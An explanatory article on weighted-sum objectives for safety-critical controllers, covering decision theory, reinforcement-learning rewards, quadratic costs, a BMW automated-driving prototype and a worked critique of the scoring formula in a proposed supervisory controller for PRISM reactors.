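# Weighted-sum objectives for safety-critical AI controllers, and the problems with fixed weights

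## What is a weighted-sum objective?

A weighted-sum objective is a formula that combines several scores for a system's performance into one number. The designer gives each score a fixed weight, and the formula multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Engineers use these formulas to set goals for automatic controllers. For example, a power grid controller has to maintain the electricity supply, hold down fuel costs and keep equipment away from its physical limits. These aims conflict, and the weights determine how much of one is worth giving up for a given gain in another. Government analysts use the same formula to compare policy options, and machine-learning researchers use it to train robots and driving software.

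### Controllers and policies

A controller is a system that repeatedly observes a plant, a vehicle or a network and chooses an action. IEEE's *Control Systems* describes this loop in three steps: sensors read the current state of a physical process, a computer works out a correction, and actuators (motors, valves, switches) apply it. The usual example is a household thermostat, which measures a building's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heating on or off. According to *Overview of the Field*, a chapter from a survey of control engineering, heating equipment and sensors react with a delay, so a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the room reaches the target.

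A thermostat has one target, so it needs no weights. Many other controllers have no single target value and instead look for actions that maximise or minimise some number. The theory behind them, optimal control, advanced greatly in the 1960s, when mathematicians worked out the precise conditions under which a controller minimises a given cost function. Someone has to write that cost function before the theory can be applied.

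A controller's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. A policy for a dam might include the line "if the lake is nearly full and rain is on the way, open the gates halfway". *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a policy as a map from each state of the system to a set of probabilities over actions. If a policy always picks the same action in a given state, that action has probability 1. A policy can be a table, an equation or a large neural network, but it has to cover every state the controller can meet.

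### The formula

An attribute is one measured quantity that enters the objective. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to do two things with such a list: put a number on each item, and combine the numbers into one. With three attributes, the weighted sum does the combining like this:

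U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + w3·u3

Here u1, u2 and u3 are the scores on the three attributes, w1, w2 and w3 are their weights, and U is the total. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from the UK civil service's Government Analysis Function (2024), gives the same formula with other letters as the standard way to compare options that differ in several respects. Machine learning researchers call it linear scalarization, because it reduces a list of numbers to a single number (a scalar) by a linear formula. By convention no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1, as in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Making the weights add up to 1 doesn't affect the ranking, because only the ratios between them matter. Doubling every weight, for example, would double every total and leave the ranking unchanged.

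The raw measurements come in units that nobody can sensibly add, such as megawatt-hours, pounds and degrees. The designer therefore normalises them first, which means putting them all on a common scale, here from 0 to 1. The simplest method fixes a worst and a best value for each attribute and draws a straight line between them:

score = (measured value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

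Suppose running a small grid costs between £20,000 an hour at best and £60,000 at worst. An hour that costs £30,000 then scores (30 − 60)/(20 − 60) = 0.75. The designer chooses both end points. If the designer set the worst case at £100,000 instead, the same hour would score 0.875, and a saving of £1,000 would add 0.0125 to the score rather than 0.025. Cost would then count for half as much in the total, even with the same weight. So a weight of 0.3 means little without the range used to calculate the score it multiplies.

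The score can follow a curve between the worst and best values. In the Government Analysis Function's worked example of a crisis response service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a 100-point scale, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Linear scalarization is linear only in how it adds the scores, so the designer can still make each score a nonlinear function of the quantity it measures.

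A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that good scores on some attributes can make up for a bad score on another. It also assumes what decision analysts call mutual preferential independence, which means that the rate at which the designer would trade one attribute for a second does not depend on the level of a third. According to the Government Analysis Function's guide, a practical sign that this assumption has failed is that people answer "it depends" when an analyst asks about a trade-off. For example, a grid operator asked how much extra load is worth a given saving might say that it depends on how hot the equipment already is. In such cases, the guide first advises looking again at the list of attributes, which is usually simpler than adopting a different formula.

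A score of 0 marks the worst end of the chosen range and does not mean that the option has no value. So although the gaps between totals can be compared, a plan with a total of 0.8 is not twice as good as one with 0.4.

### Ranking plans and training policies

The formula has two different uses. The first is to rank a handful of existing candidate plans at the moment of decision. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK government's appraisal manual, works through an example with four policy options for boosting innovation in high-end manufacturing. Stakeholders and experts score each option from 0 to 100 on four criteria and agree on the weights.

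| Option | Criterion 1 (weight 25%) | Criterion 2 (weight 50%) | Criterion 3 (weight 10%) | Criterion 4 (weight 15%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 32.5 |

Option A's total is 0.25 × 100 + 0.50 × 75 + 0.10 × 75 + 0.15 × 100 = 85. Option C does best on the criterion with the largest weight but comes second overall, because A's scores on the other three criteria compensate for its lower score on that one. A controller can use the formula by generating a few plans every hour, computing U for each and carrying out the plan with the highest total. An operator who doubts the result can read the list and the scores.

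In the second use, the weighted sum serves as the reward for a controller that learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, the controller observes the state and acts, then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The training algorithm adjusts the controller's policy to raise the total reward over time. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The controller's designers might write a reward that adds points for power output at each time step, deducts points for each step in which farmers get too little water, and deducts a large number of points for a flood.

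The total matters here, and it can point the other way from the next reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that provides network coverage and is running low on battery. It can stay above a dense crowd of users and collect a high reward now, or fly off to recharge. Put some invented numbers on the choice. If the drone stays, it earns 1 in each of the next two steps and then nothing, because the battery is flat. If it leaves, it earns nothing for two steps and then 1 in each of the following eight. Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards at a discount:

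total = R1 + γ·R2 + γ²·R3 + …

R1 is the next reward, R2 is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, staying is worth 1.9 and leaving is worth about 4.6. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so staying is worth more.

Chance enters as well. Rain, demand and equipment faults vary from one run to the next, so the same policy can produce many different totals. The usual aim of training is therefore the highest expected total, which is the average over all possible runs, each counting in proportion to its probability. For a weighted sum this average has a convenient form. Write V1, V2 and V3 for the expected totals of the three attribute scores under some policy. Then:

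expected total of U = w1·V1 + w2·V2 + w3·V3

The equation holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The designer gets the same result whether they weight the scores at every step and add them up over time, or add up each attribute separately and apply the weights at the end. Most other formulas lack this property. If the designers cared about the lowest of the three totals, for instance, they could not get it by using the lowest of the three scores as the reward at each step. Hayes and colleagues note that a non-linear preference like this can make it mathematically impossible, within many reinforcement-learning methods, to combine the attributes into one reward in advance.

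A designer who ranks plans can see what each set of weights would select, but one who trains a policy has to set the weights before seeing what behaviour they produce. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power output need not double the power that the trained policy delivers.

### One quantity under several names

Control engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers came to this problem separately, and each field has its own vocabulary. Knox and colleagues match up the terms, which differ mainly in whether they refer to a whole run or a single step, and in whether higher values are good or bad.

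| Field | Name for the score of a whole run | Name for the score of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Control theory and motion planning | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
| Utility theory | utility | none in common use |
| Optimization | objective | none in common use |

Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a reward equal to its negative, so a cost of 3 is equivalent to a reward of −3. Results about badly designed rewards therefore also apply to badly designed cost functions, and Knox and colleagues present their findings as applying to both.

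### Constraints, proxies and the Pareto front

A constraint is a limit that a plan or policy must meet, however well it scores elsewhere. For example, a rule that a cable must stay below 90 °C is a constraint, whereas deducting points for every degree above 90 °C adds a term to the sum, which other terms can outweigh. Under the Government Analysis Function's guide, analysts can combine constraints with weights by setting an absolute minimum on a criterion, removing the options that fall short, and applying the weights to the rest.

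The true objective is what the designers and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for part of it. In the same guide, the distance from a site to the nearest trunk road is a proxy for good road connections. Some of the driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues reviewed gave points for staying close to the centre of the lane, which usually accompanies good driving but is not the same thing.

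A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one attribute without doing worse on another. The same test works for plans, such as the four options in the table above. Option A beats option B on every criterion, so B is off the front. The other three are on it because C is the best of the four on criterion 2, D is the best on criterion 3, and A is the best on criteria 1 and 4. The choice among A, C and D depends on how much each criterion counts, which the scores don't show. Hayes and colleagues likewise point out that without further information about preferences, the expected totals give only a partial order of policies, in which some pairs cannot be ranked.

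### A transformer with three weights

An invented case, small enough to work out by hand, brings these pieces together. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity as it passes from one part of a grid to another, and it heats up as it carries more power. Each hour a controller decides whether to run one such transformer at full load or at reduced load. Its designers have normalised three attributes to a scale from 0 to 1 and have set the weights by hand:

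U = 0.2 × reliability + 0.3 × efficiency + 0.5 × safety

Full load raises the efficiency score by 0.05 over reduced load. The safety score is 1 in an hour without a fire and 0 in an hour with one. This example holds the reliability score constant to keep the arithmetic short. The controller can use U to rank its two options at the start of each hour, or a training algorithm can use U as the reward for teaching the controller a policy. The formula doesn't include the probability of a fire, which depends on the load and on conditions such as the heat outdoors.

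## Why do engineers combine reliability, efficiency and safety in one number?

The transformer's controller cannot predict with certainty whether a fire will break out in the next hour, so each of its options is a gamble. The main theoretical argument for using one number comes from decision theory's standard account of how to choose between gambles.

### Expected utility

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

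- The person can compare any two gambles (completeness).
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity).
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Someone who prefers A to B still prefers A after mixing both with the same chance of C (independence).

They proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they had given every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility. The numbers come from the person's preferences. Suppose a grid operator gives a normal night a utility of 1 and a region-wide blackout a utility of 0, and ranks a planned one-hour power cut in one district between them. If the operator is indifferent between that cut and a gamble with a 99% chance of a normal night and a 1% chance of a blackout, the cut has a utility of 0.99.

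The theorem also implies that if no utility function fits a controller's choices, the controller breaks at least one of the conditions. A controller that breaks transitivity might switch from plan A to plan B, from B to C and from C back to A, with wear on the equipment each time. But the theorem only requires one number per outcome. It doesn't specify how that number depends on reliability, cost and safety, and a weighted sum is only one possibility.

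### When separate scores can be added

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa address this question in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard text on multi-attribute utility theory. A designer with three attributes, each at ten possible levels, faces 1,000 combinations, too many to rate individually. If the utility of a combination is a weighted sum of separate scores for each attribute, the designer needs only 30 ratings and three weights. How the attributes interact determines whether a weighted sum is valid. In a reactor-control report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Development of a First-of-a-Kind Deterministic Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System* (2015), Cetiner, Kisner and colleagues count this dependence among the important findings of modern utility theory.

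Mutual preferential independence, the condition in the UK government's guide, is enough when each option's outcome is certain. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains that it lets an additive function represent ordinal preferences, meaning how the outcomes rank. Comparing gambles requires a stronger condition, additive independence, because expected utility also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Under additive independence, preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, not on how the attributes vary together.

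Cooling pumps break this condition. Suppose a plant has two pumps and can run on either one. The second pump adds a little security while the first is working, and it is all that prevents overheating once the first has failed. Let the utility be 1 with both pumps working, 0.95 with one and 0 with neither. Now compare two designs:

- In the first, the pumps share a power supply, so there is a 50% chance that both work and a 50% chance that neither does.
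- In the second, exactly one pump works, and each is equally likely to be the one.

Each pump works half the time in both designs. Any weighted sum of the pumps' separate scores therefore has the same expected value for both designs, although their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.95.

The designer can repair this by scoring the number of working pumps as a single attribute, on a curve that runs from 0 to 0.95 to 1. This follows the government guide's advice to look again at the list of attributes first. Keeney and Raiffa's theory also allows terms for interactions. If p1 and p2 equal 1 when a pump works and 0 when it doesn't, this formula gives the right utility in every case:

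U = 0.95·p1 + 0.95·p2 − 0.9·p1·p2

However, the number of interaction terms grows quickly. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and the designer would have to set a coefficient for each. The plain sum is justified only if the designer can find attributes that each contribute value independently of the others.

### Quadratic costs and Bryson's rule

Control engineers came to weighted sums by way of the linear-quadratic regulator, which Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960. It applies to a plant whose next state is a linear function of its present state and the controller's action. The controller minimises this cost, added up over time:

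J = Σ (xᵀQx + aᵀRa)

Here x is the list of deviations from target and a is the list of control actions, such as valve movements. Q and R are square tables (matrices) of weights. When every entry off the diagonal is zero, the cost of a step is a weighted sum of squares, q1·x1² + q2·x2² + r1·a1², and so on. Doubling a deviation quadruples its contribution to the cost.

This cost function makes the best policy easy to compute. Before the controller starts, the engineer solves one matrix equation, the Riccati equation, and the solution gives the best policy for every state in the form a = −Kx. While running, the controller only has to multiply the measured deviations by the fixed matrix K.

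The engineer still has to choose Q and R. Bryson's rule, named after the American control engineer Arthur Bryson, sets each weight to one over the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. Cetiner and colleagues mention the balancing of electricity generation against load as a possible use for a quadratic cost, so take a small island grid with two variables. Its operators will accept a frequency deviation of up to 0.2 Hz and a power correction of up to 5 MW:

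- weight on frequency: 1/0.2² = 25
- weight on correction: 1/5² = 0.04

A deviation of 0.2 Hz now adds 1 to the objective, and so does a correction of 5 MW. With both terms on a common scale, the engineer has a sensible starting point for simulation and adjustment. Suppose that adding 5 MW for one step raises the frequency by 0.2 Hz. The Riccati equation then gives a policy that removes about 62% of any deviation at each step, so a shortfall of 0.1 Hz brings a correction of about 1.5 MW. If the engineer makes the weight on corrections ten times as large, the policy removes 27% of the deviation at each step, and the correction falls to about 0.7 MW.

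Bryson's rule sets the weights from acceptable limits, but the resulting objective doesn't enforce those limits. A step with a deviation of 0.28 Hz and no correction scores 1.96, while a step with a deviation of 0.2 Hz and a 5 MW correction scores 2. Lower scores are better, so the first step ranks as better even though its deviation exceeds the 0.2 Hz limit.

### Limits as penalty terms

In model predictive control, the engineer can write limits directly into the optimization problem as constraints, such as the 90 °C limit on a cable. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of actions that minimizes the objective over a short horizon, perhaps the next hour, subject to these constraints. It carries out the first action, takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

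Difficulties arise when no plan can meet the constraint. If a neighbouring line fails and the cable is already at 92 °C, every plan starts in violation, and the solver returns no answer just when the plant needs one. Engineers therefore often soften the limit with a slack variable s, which measures the excess:

temperature ≤ 90 + s, with s ≥ 0

cost = running cost + ρ·s

The weight ρ (rho) is the penalty for each degree over the limit. The problem now always has a solution, and the limit has become another term in the sum.

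Whether a penalty keeps a controller within a limit depends on the penalty's shape and size. Suppose running a cable above its 90 °C limit saves £40 per degree. With a linear penalty of £50 per degree, exceeding the limit always costs more than it saves. With a quadratic penalty of £50 times s², where s is the number of degrees above the limit, the first fraction of a degree costs almost nothing, so the cheapest plan runs the cable 0.4 °C too hot. A linear penalty gives the same plan as a hard constraint, whenever that constraint can be met, if the penalty per degree is larger than the most the controller could save by relaxing the limit by one degree. But savings change with conditions. If a shortage raises the saving to £60 per degree, the £50 penalty no longer keeps the cable within its limit.

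### A single reward for training

More fundamentally, learning controllers need one number because their training algorithm compares the result of an action with what it had predicted, then makes that action more or less likely in future. If an action did better than predicted on cost but worse on safety, the algorithm needs a way to combine the two results to determine which change to make.

A grid-control system from 2025 shows where the weights enter. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained controllers that relieve overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations, which sends the power along other routes. Their reward has three terms:

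| Term | What it measures | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Line loading | spare capacity on each power line | the sum of the squared spare capacities; an overloaded line adds 0 |
| Topological deviation | number of substations that differ from their default layout | a bonus for none, a small penalty for a few, a larger one for many |
| Switching frequency | number of switching actions within a set period, such as an hour | a baseline score for none, with penalties for low and high numbers |

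The algorithm separately estimates how much better or worse an action turned out on each of the three terms. It then multiplies the estimates by weights that add up to 1 and trains on the sum. An outer algorithm picks the weights, starting with sets that put all the weight on one term. This produces several policies for operators to choose from.

In simulation, Lautenbacher and colleagues found these policies 30% more successful than the usual single-objective policy at preventing grid failure when lines were knocked out. This supports putting more than one aim into the reward, but the test grid had only five substations. They also selected the policy that kept the grid running longest in each run, so some of the gain may come from having several candidates to choose from. Compensation can also occur within a single term. In their line-loading formula, two identical lines with half their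 capacity spare score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whereas one line with 90% spare and one overloaded line score 0.81.

### What the single number buys

Most importantly, a single number gives a complete ranking of policies, because any two can be compared by their totals. A controller that must act every few seconds can't wait for its operators to choose a policy from the Pareto front.

A single weighted score is also quick to compute. *Towards Tactical Lane Change Behavior Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich and Maurer) requires a driving system to make decisions such as lane changes in under 100 milliseconds. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making in Highway using a Hybrid Approach* (Çaldıran, Baglayici and colleagues) uses weighted scores in its motorway software partly because richer models, which plan for how the traffic might respond, take too much computation to run in real time.

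A weighted sum is also easier to extend than a set of rules. A table of rules that covers every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows, and an eleventh condition doubles that number. To add the same condition to a weighted sum, the designer adds one score and one weight. Cetiner and colleagues cite this as an advantage of utility functions in automated driving, along with being able to compare several criteria quantitatively.

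Finally, writing down the weights lets a regulator or a colleague dispute the trade-off. Someone has to make this judgement under any design, and Cetiner and colleagues argue that the designers' subjectivity is no different from that of plant operators interpreting written procedures. The total is less informative than the weights, though. Ulbrich and Maurer found it useful to keep separate scores for whether a lane change was possible and whether it was beneficial, because their planner could then identify which of the two produced a good total.

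Cetiner and colleagues wrote in 2015 that utility theory had found little support among control engineers, and they listed three objections. One is that maximising utility can't be consistently rational when several parties interact and their interests are not simply opposed, as when two drivers merge into one lane. Another is that real situations don't justify the independence axiom, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The third is that utility functions stay the same while the plant changes, which they thought engineers could remedy with periodic updates. They cited automated cars that combined utilities with rules as evidence that the difficulties were manageable.

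### BMW's motorway prototype

*Highly Automated Driving on Freeways in Real Traffic Using a Probabilistic Framework* (Ardelt, Coester and Kaempchen, 2012) describes the design of one of these cars, which BMW built. According to Cetiner and colleagues, the software rated each lane by a weighted sum of scores for attributes of the driver's settings (such as the desired speed), the car itself and the surrounding traffic. Because the sensors were imprecise, each score was a probability distribution instead of a single value. A separate set of rules then checked that the chosen lane change would be legal and safe.

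Çaldıran and colleagues describe a later, similar system in more detail. The terms include the car's speed, the time gaps between vehicles, the presence of lorries and the number of lane changes needed. The speed term is minus the gap between desired and actual speed, divided by the desired speed, so it is −0.25 for a car set to 120 km/h but travelling at 90 km/h. The team set the weights by trial. The software requests a lane change when the probability that another lane is better passes a threshold, and a separate module then looks for a safe gap. If it finds none, the car stays in its lane, however high the other lane's score.

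*Autonomes Fahren auf der Autobahn*, a paper by Rauch, Aeberhard and colleagues at BMW, reports that the company's car first drove from Munich to Ingolstadt without driver intervention on 16 June 2011. It covered about 65 km of the A9 motorway in about 40 minutes, in dense traffic, and made 32 automated lane changes without aborting any. BMWBlog (2011) reported that the team had completed nearly 5,000 test kilometres by the end of August.

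The run shows that a controller with weighted scores inside it can work on a public road, but it is weaker evidence about the scores themselves. Rauch and colleagues attribute the car's decisions to decision trees, which switched it between states such as keeping its lane, approaching a gap and changing lane, according to which of eight zones around the car were free. They don't mention a weighted sum, so we can't tell how much the scores and the rules each contributed to the result. The driver also remained responsible and had to keep watching the traffic. The car could not yet recognise or drive through roadworks, and Rauch and colleagues listed lost cargo and burst lorry tyres among the special situations it could not yet handle.

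## What does such an objective look like in a nuclear plant design?

In 2015, Cetiner and colleagues designed a controller for a nuclear reactor called PRISM, citing BMW's mix of scores and rules as a precedent. Their report includes the scoring formula, the curve behind the scores and the limits for most of the plant's main variables, so a reader can work out which plans the controller would choose.

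PRISM is a General Electric design for a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A full plant has nine reactors in three blocks of three, and each block drives one turbine. According to *Supervisory Control System for Multi-Modular Advanced Reactors* (Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2016), the proposed crew is at least eight licensed operators for all nine reactors, whereas US rules at the time would have required at least 24 to 30. A crew that small needs software to take over some of the operators' decisions.

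The supervisory controller picks a plan when equipment fails and leaves lower-level controllers to move the valves and control rods. Its main goal is to avoid a trip, an automatic shutdown by the plant's protection system.

### From a fault to a chosen plan

After a fault, the 2015 design goes through five steps:

1. A risk model proposes plans. It uses event trees, which branch wherever an action could work or fail, and fault trees, which trace each failure back to individual components. Each plan gets a likelihood of success, meaning the probability that it avoids a trip.
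2. A simulation that runs faster than real time projects how the plant would respond to each plan until it settles. It records the worst value that each tracked variable reaches.
3. The controller eliminates any plan whose projected values breach a trip limit.
4. It scores each remaining plan from the recorded worst values.
5. The plan with the highest score wins, and a more detailed simulation tests it before the controller carries it out.

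The score in step 4 is the likelihood of success multiplied by a weighted sum of nine utilities:

U = p × (w1·u1 + w2·u2 + … + w9·u9)

Here p is the plan's likelihood of success, and each u measures how close one plant variable stays to its normal value.

Step 3 is a constraint, so it rejects any plan that breaches a trip limit in the simulation, however well the plan would score. But the constraint depends on the simulation's accuracy. A plan with a simulated peak temperature 3 °C below a limit goes on to scoring, and it will still trip the reactor if the simulation underestimates the peak by more than 3 °C.

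Cetiner and colleagues classed the controller as not safety-related, partly to spare the plant's vendor and owner an undue regulatory burden. The controller may not perform a safety function, interfere with a safety system or override an operator. The design assumes that if the controller fails to act, a separate protection system will shut the reactor down automatically. A bad choice of plan should therefore lead to an unnecessary shutdown rather than a damaged core, if the protection system works. The 2016 version reduces the controller's authority as conditions worsen. In the normal range it acts alone, at the alert stage it acts and informs the operator, and at the alarm stage it needs the operator's approval.

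### Nine variables and one curve

The protection system trips the reactor on five variables: the neutron flux in the core, the core outlet temperature, the temperature of the sodium pool that feeds the core, the pump discharge pressure and the sodium level in the primary loop. Cetiner and colleagues built their nine utilities on these five and on four others that they considered important for decisions. Their preliminary list gives these limits:

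| Variable | Allowed range | Normal range | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise across the core (°C) | 132.2–162.2 | 142.2–152.2 | 147.2 |
| Core outlet temperature (°C) | 453.3–483.3 | 463.3–473.3 | 468.3 |
| Core inlet temperature (°C) | 306.1–336.1 | 316.1–326.1 | 321.1 |
| Pump discharge pressure (kPa) | 807–847 | 817–837 | 827 |
| Sodium level, primary loop (m) | 9–15 | 10–14 | 12 |
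| Sodium level, intermediate loop (m) | 2–8 | 3–7 | 5 |
| Water level, steam generator drum (m) | 2–8 | 3–7 | 5 |
| Feedwater flow (kg/s) | 242–302 | 262–282 | 272 |
| Neutron flux | to be determined | to be determined | to be determined |

The controller first converts each variable to a number x, which is 0 at the bottom of the allowed range and 1 at the top. The nominal value sits at 0.5. For the outlet temperature, the normal range runs from x = 1/3 to x = 2/3. A bell-shaped curve then turns x into a utility:

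u = a·exp(−(x − 0.5)² / 2σ²) − b

The width of the bell is σ (sigma). The designers chose a and b so that the utility is 1 at the nominal value, 0 at the edges of the normal range and negative outside it. In their worked example σ is 0.15, which gives a = 2.171 and b = 1.171. The report prints the formula with "+ b", but that must be a mistake, because the condition a − b = 1 makes the peak equal to 1 only if b is subtracted.

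Putting outlet temperatures into this curve gives the following scores, which don't appear in the report:

| Outlet temperature | x | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 468.3 °C (nominal) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 473.3 °C (edge of normal range) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 476.3 °C | 0.77 | −0.72 |
| 480.3 °C | 0.90 | −1.11 |
| 483.3 °C (limit) | 1.00 | −1.16 |

Cetiner and colleagues describe their utilities as running from minus infinity up to 1, so that a variable in a seriously degraded state can pull down the whole sum. This curve can't do that, because the exponential term never falls below zero, so the utility never falls below −1.17. The curve also flattens in the wrong place, so further heating barely changes the score when the outlet is close to a trip. The first 3 °C above the normal range lower the utility by 0.72, while the last 3 °C before the limit lower it by 0.05.

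Increasing σ widens the bell curve and lowers its minimum value, but only up to a point, because the curve approaches a parabola. For the outlet temperature, that parabola reaches −8 at the temperature limit. Eight other variables at their nominal values would add 8 in total, cancelling this penalty.

### A hot core with a good score

The sum allows compensation, and a small invented test shows how much. Give all nine variables the same curve, set every weight to 1, and suppose that two plans are equally likely to succeed:

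- Plan A keeps eight variables at their nominal values and lets the outlet temperature reach 480.3 °C, 3 °C below its limit. It scores 8 − 1.11 = 6.89.
- Plan B lets all nine variables drift slightly, to x = 0.42, which for the outlet temperature is 465.9 °C. Every variable stays inside its normal range. Each one scores 0.712, and the total is 6.41.

The controller picks plan A. An operator would probably pick plan B, since nothing in it comes near a limit, whereas plan A leaves a margin of 3 °C for errors in the simulation. The formula penalizes nine small deviations more than one large one because a plan can lose at most 2.17 points for any single variable.

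This test has a fault in its list of variables, because one of them, the temperature rise across the core, is the outlet temperature minus the inlet temperature. If the outlet reaches 480.3 °C while the inlet stays at 321.1 °C, the rise is 159.2 °C, which is also 3 °C below its limit. A physically possible plan A therefore has two bad variables, and its score falls to 7 − 2.22 = 4.78, so plan B now scores higher. But if plan B's variables drift a little further, to x = 0.38, the plan scores only 3.65 even though they are all still inside their normal ranges, and the controller chooses plan A again, with its hot core.

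The overlap also gives equally weighted variables unequal influence. Overheating at the outlet counts at least twice, through the outlet temperature and through whichever of the other two temperatures moves with it. The sodium level in the primary loop counts once, and its utility falls less because its normal range takes up more of its allowed range. If σ is 0.15 for this variable too, its utility can't fall below −0.09. A drop in the sodium level to just above the trip limit would then lower a plan's score by about 1.1 points, roughly half the reduction that the outlet temperature alone can cause.

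The result also depends on σ, the width of the curve. With σ at 0.20, the original plan A scores 6.05 and the original plan B scores 6.64, so the ranking reverses without any change in the weights. In effect, σ is another hand-set weight. It is harder to notice than the ones marked w, and the report gives no method for choosing it.

### Multiplying by the likelihood of success

The other weak point in the formula is p. Multiplying by the likelihood of success works as intended while the weighted sums are positive: a plan with a sum of 6 and a 90% chance of success scores 5.4, and the same plan with a 50% chance scores 3. When the sums are negative, the multiplication favours the plan less likely to succeed. Take two plans that both have a sum of −1:

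- With a likelihood of 0.9, the score is −0.9.
- With a likelihood of 0.5, the score is −0.5, which is higher, so this plan wins.

A formula that ranks a trip above a plan that keeps the reactor running in a degraded state contradicts the controller's purpose, which is to avoid trips. Multiplying a plan's utility by its probability of success gives its expected utility if failure is worth exactly 0. If that were the value of failure, the controller should prefer failure to a success worth −1. But the designers put zero at the edge of each variable's normal range, and nothing in the report sets the value of a trip to 0.

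This can affect a decision only if every plan that survives the elimination step has a negative sum, because otherwise a plan with a positive sum will win. With the curve above, five variables at x = 0.9 and four at their nominal values give a sum of −1.55, so to make every plan's sum negative, a fault would have to push about half the variables close to their limits whatever the controller did. Such faults should be rare, but the likelihood of success matters most when they happen.

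A simple fix is to add the likelihood to the sum instead of multiplying by it. In the example, with a weight of 1, the plans would score −0.1 and −0.5, and the more reliable one would rank higher. Cetiner and colleagues come close to this elsewhere in the report, where they define the likelihood of success as another utility variable on the same 0-to-1 scale, but they still multiply by it in the final formula.

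### Equal weights and the plan to replace them

All nine weights in the 2015 design are identical. Cetiner and colleagues had looked for a method of setting them, but most of the published ones dealt with economic and financial problems and might not carry over to a reactor. They left the task to future work and outlined one possible approach:

1. Take an existing operating procedure that specifies what operators should do in a given set of disturbances.
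2. Simulate those disturbances and calculate the utilities for each available plan.
3. Scan across all combinations of weights and keep only those that lead to the decisions the procedure requires.

The scan would catch some errors of the kind in the test above. If a procedure required the original plan B, with σ at 0.15, equal weights would fail the check. With the other eight weights at 1, the weight on the outlet temperature would have to be at least 1.27 to pass. The scan also takes little computation, because the simulation doesn't use the weights and the same projected values can be reused for every combination.

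Its weakness is that it only tests disturbances that already have a written procedure. Many sets of weights might pass but lead to different decisions during a fault that no procedure covers. It could also turn out that no set reproduces every required decision, but then the designers would at least know that the problem lies in the variables or the curves.

None of the nine variables measures how much electricity the plant produces. Cetiner and colleagues say their method can include economics and maintenance as further attributes, but in this version the sum measures only how closely the plant keeps to its nominal state. They expected the sum to improve as reactor power falls, provided the lower-level controllers can hold the plant steady at reduced power. A controller that only maximised the sum would therefore tend to reduce reactor power.

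Their proposal for power reductions avoids this problem. The controller would calculate the utility at 100%, 90%, 80% and so on, and choose the highest power level at which the utility is acceptable. It would then be maximising power output, with the weighted sum as a minimum standard. Someone would still have to decide what level of utility is acceptable.

### The 2016 demonstration

In their final report on the project, Cetiner and colleagues warn that the choice of weights can significantly change a decision, and they again use equal ones. They tested the controller on a simulated fault in which the valve that feeds steam to the turbine drifts towards closed and cuts the flow by about 25%. The risk model produced five options:

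| Option | Likelihood of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 1.0 | Emergency shutdown |
| 2. Shut down reactor 1 in a controlled way | 0.8999 | 50% power |
| 3. Reduce feedwater flow, then reduce power | 0.8902 | Reduced power |
| 4. Open a bypass valve, reduce power, close the valve | 0.887 | Reduced power |
| 5. Reposition the faulty valve | 0.1 | 100% power |

Doing nothing is first on this list, even though it ends in the shutdown the controller is meant to prevent. A controller that simply took the most likely option would do nothing. The 2015 rule eliminates plans that breach a trip limit, so it would remove this option before scoring.

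The demonstration scored only options 3 and 4, for two of the block's three reactors. It used four attributes instead of nine because the plant model did not yet calculate the others. For example, the model held sodium density constant, so sodium levels could not change.

| Attribute | Option 3, reactor 1 | Option 3, reactor 2 | Option 4, reactor 1 | Option 4, reactor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core exit temperature | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
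| Sodium pool temperature | 0.03 | −0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Steam header pressure | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Steam drum water level | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average | −0.005 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

The averages for the two reactors add up to 0.17 for option 3 and 0.98 for option 4, so the controller chose option 4. The physical result supports the choice. In option 4, the bypass valve sends surplus steam to the condenser, and pressure in the header (the pipe that collects steam from all three reactors) peaks at about 76 bar. In option 3, it rises from about 66 bar to almost 84 bar.

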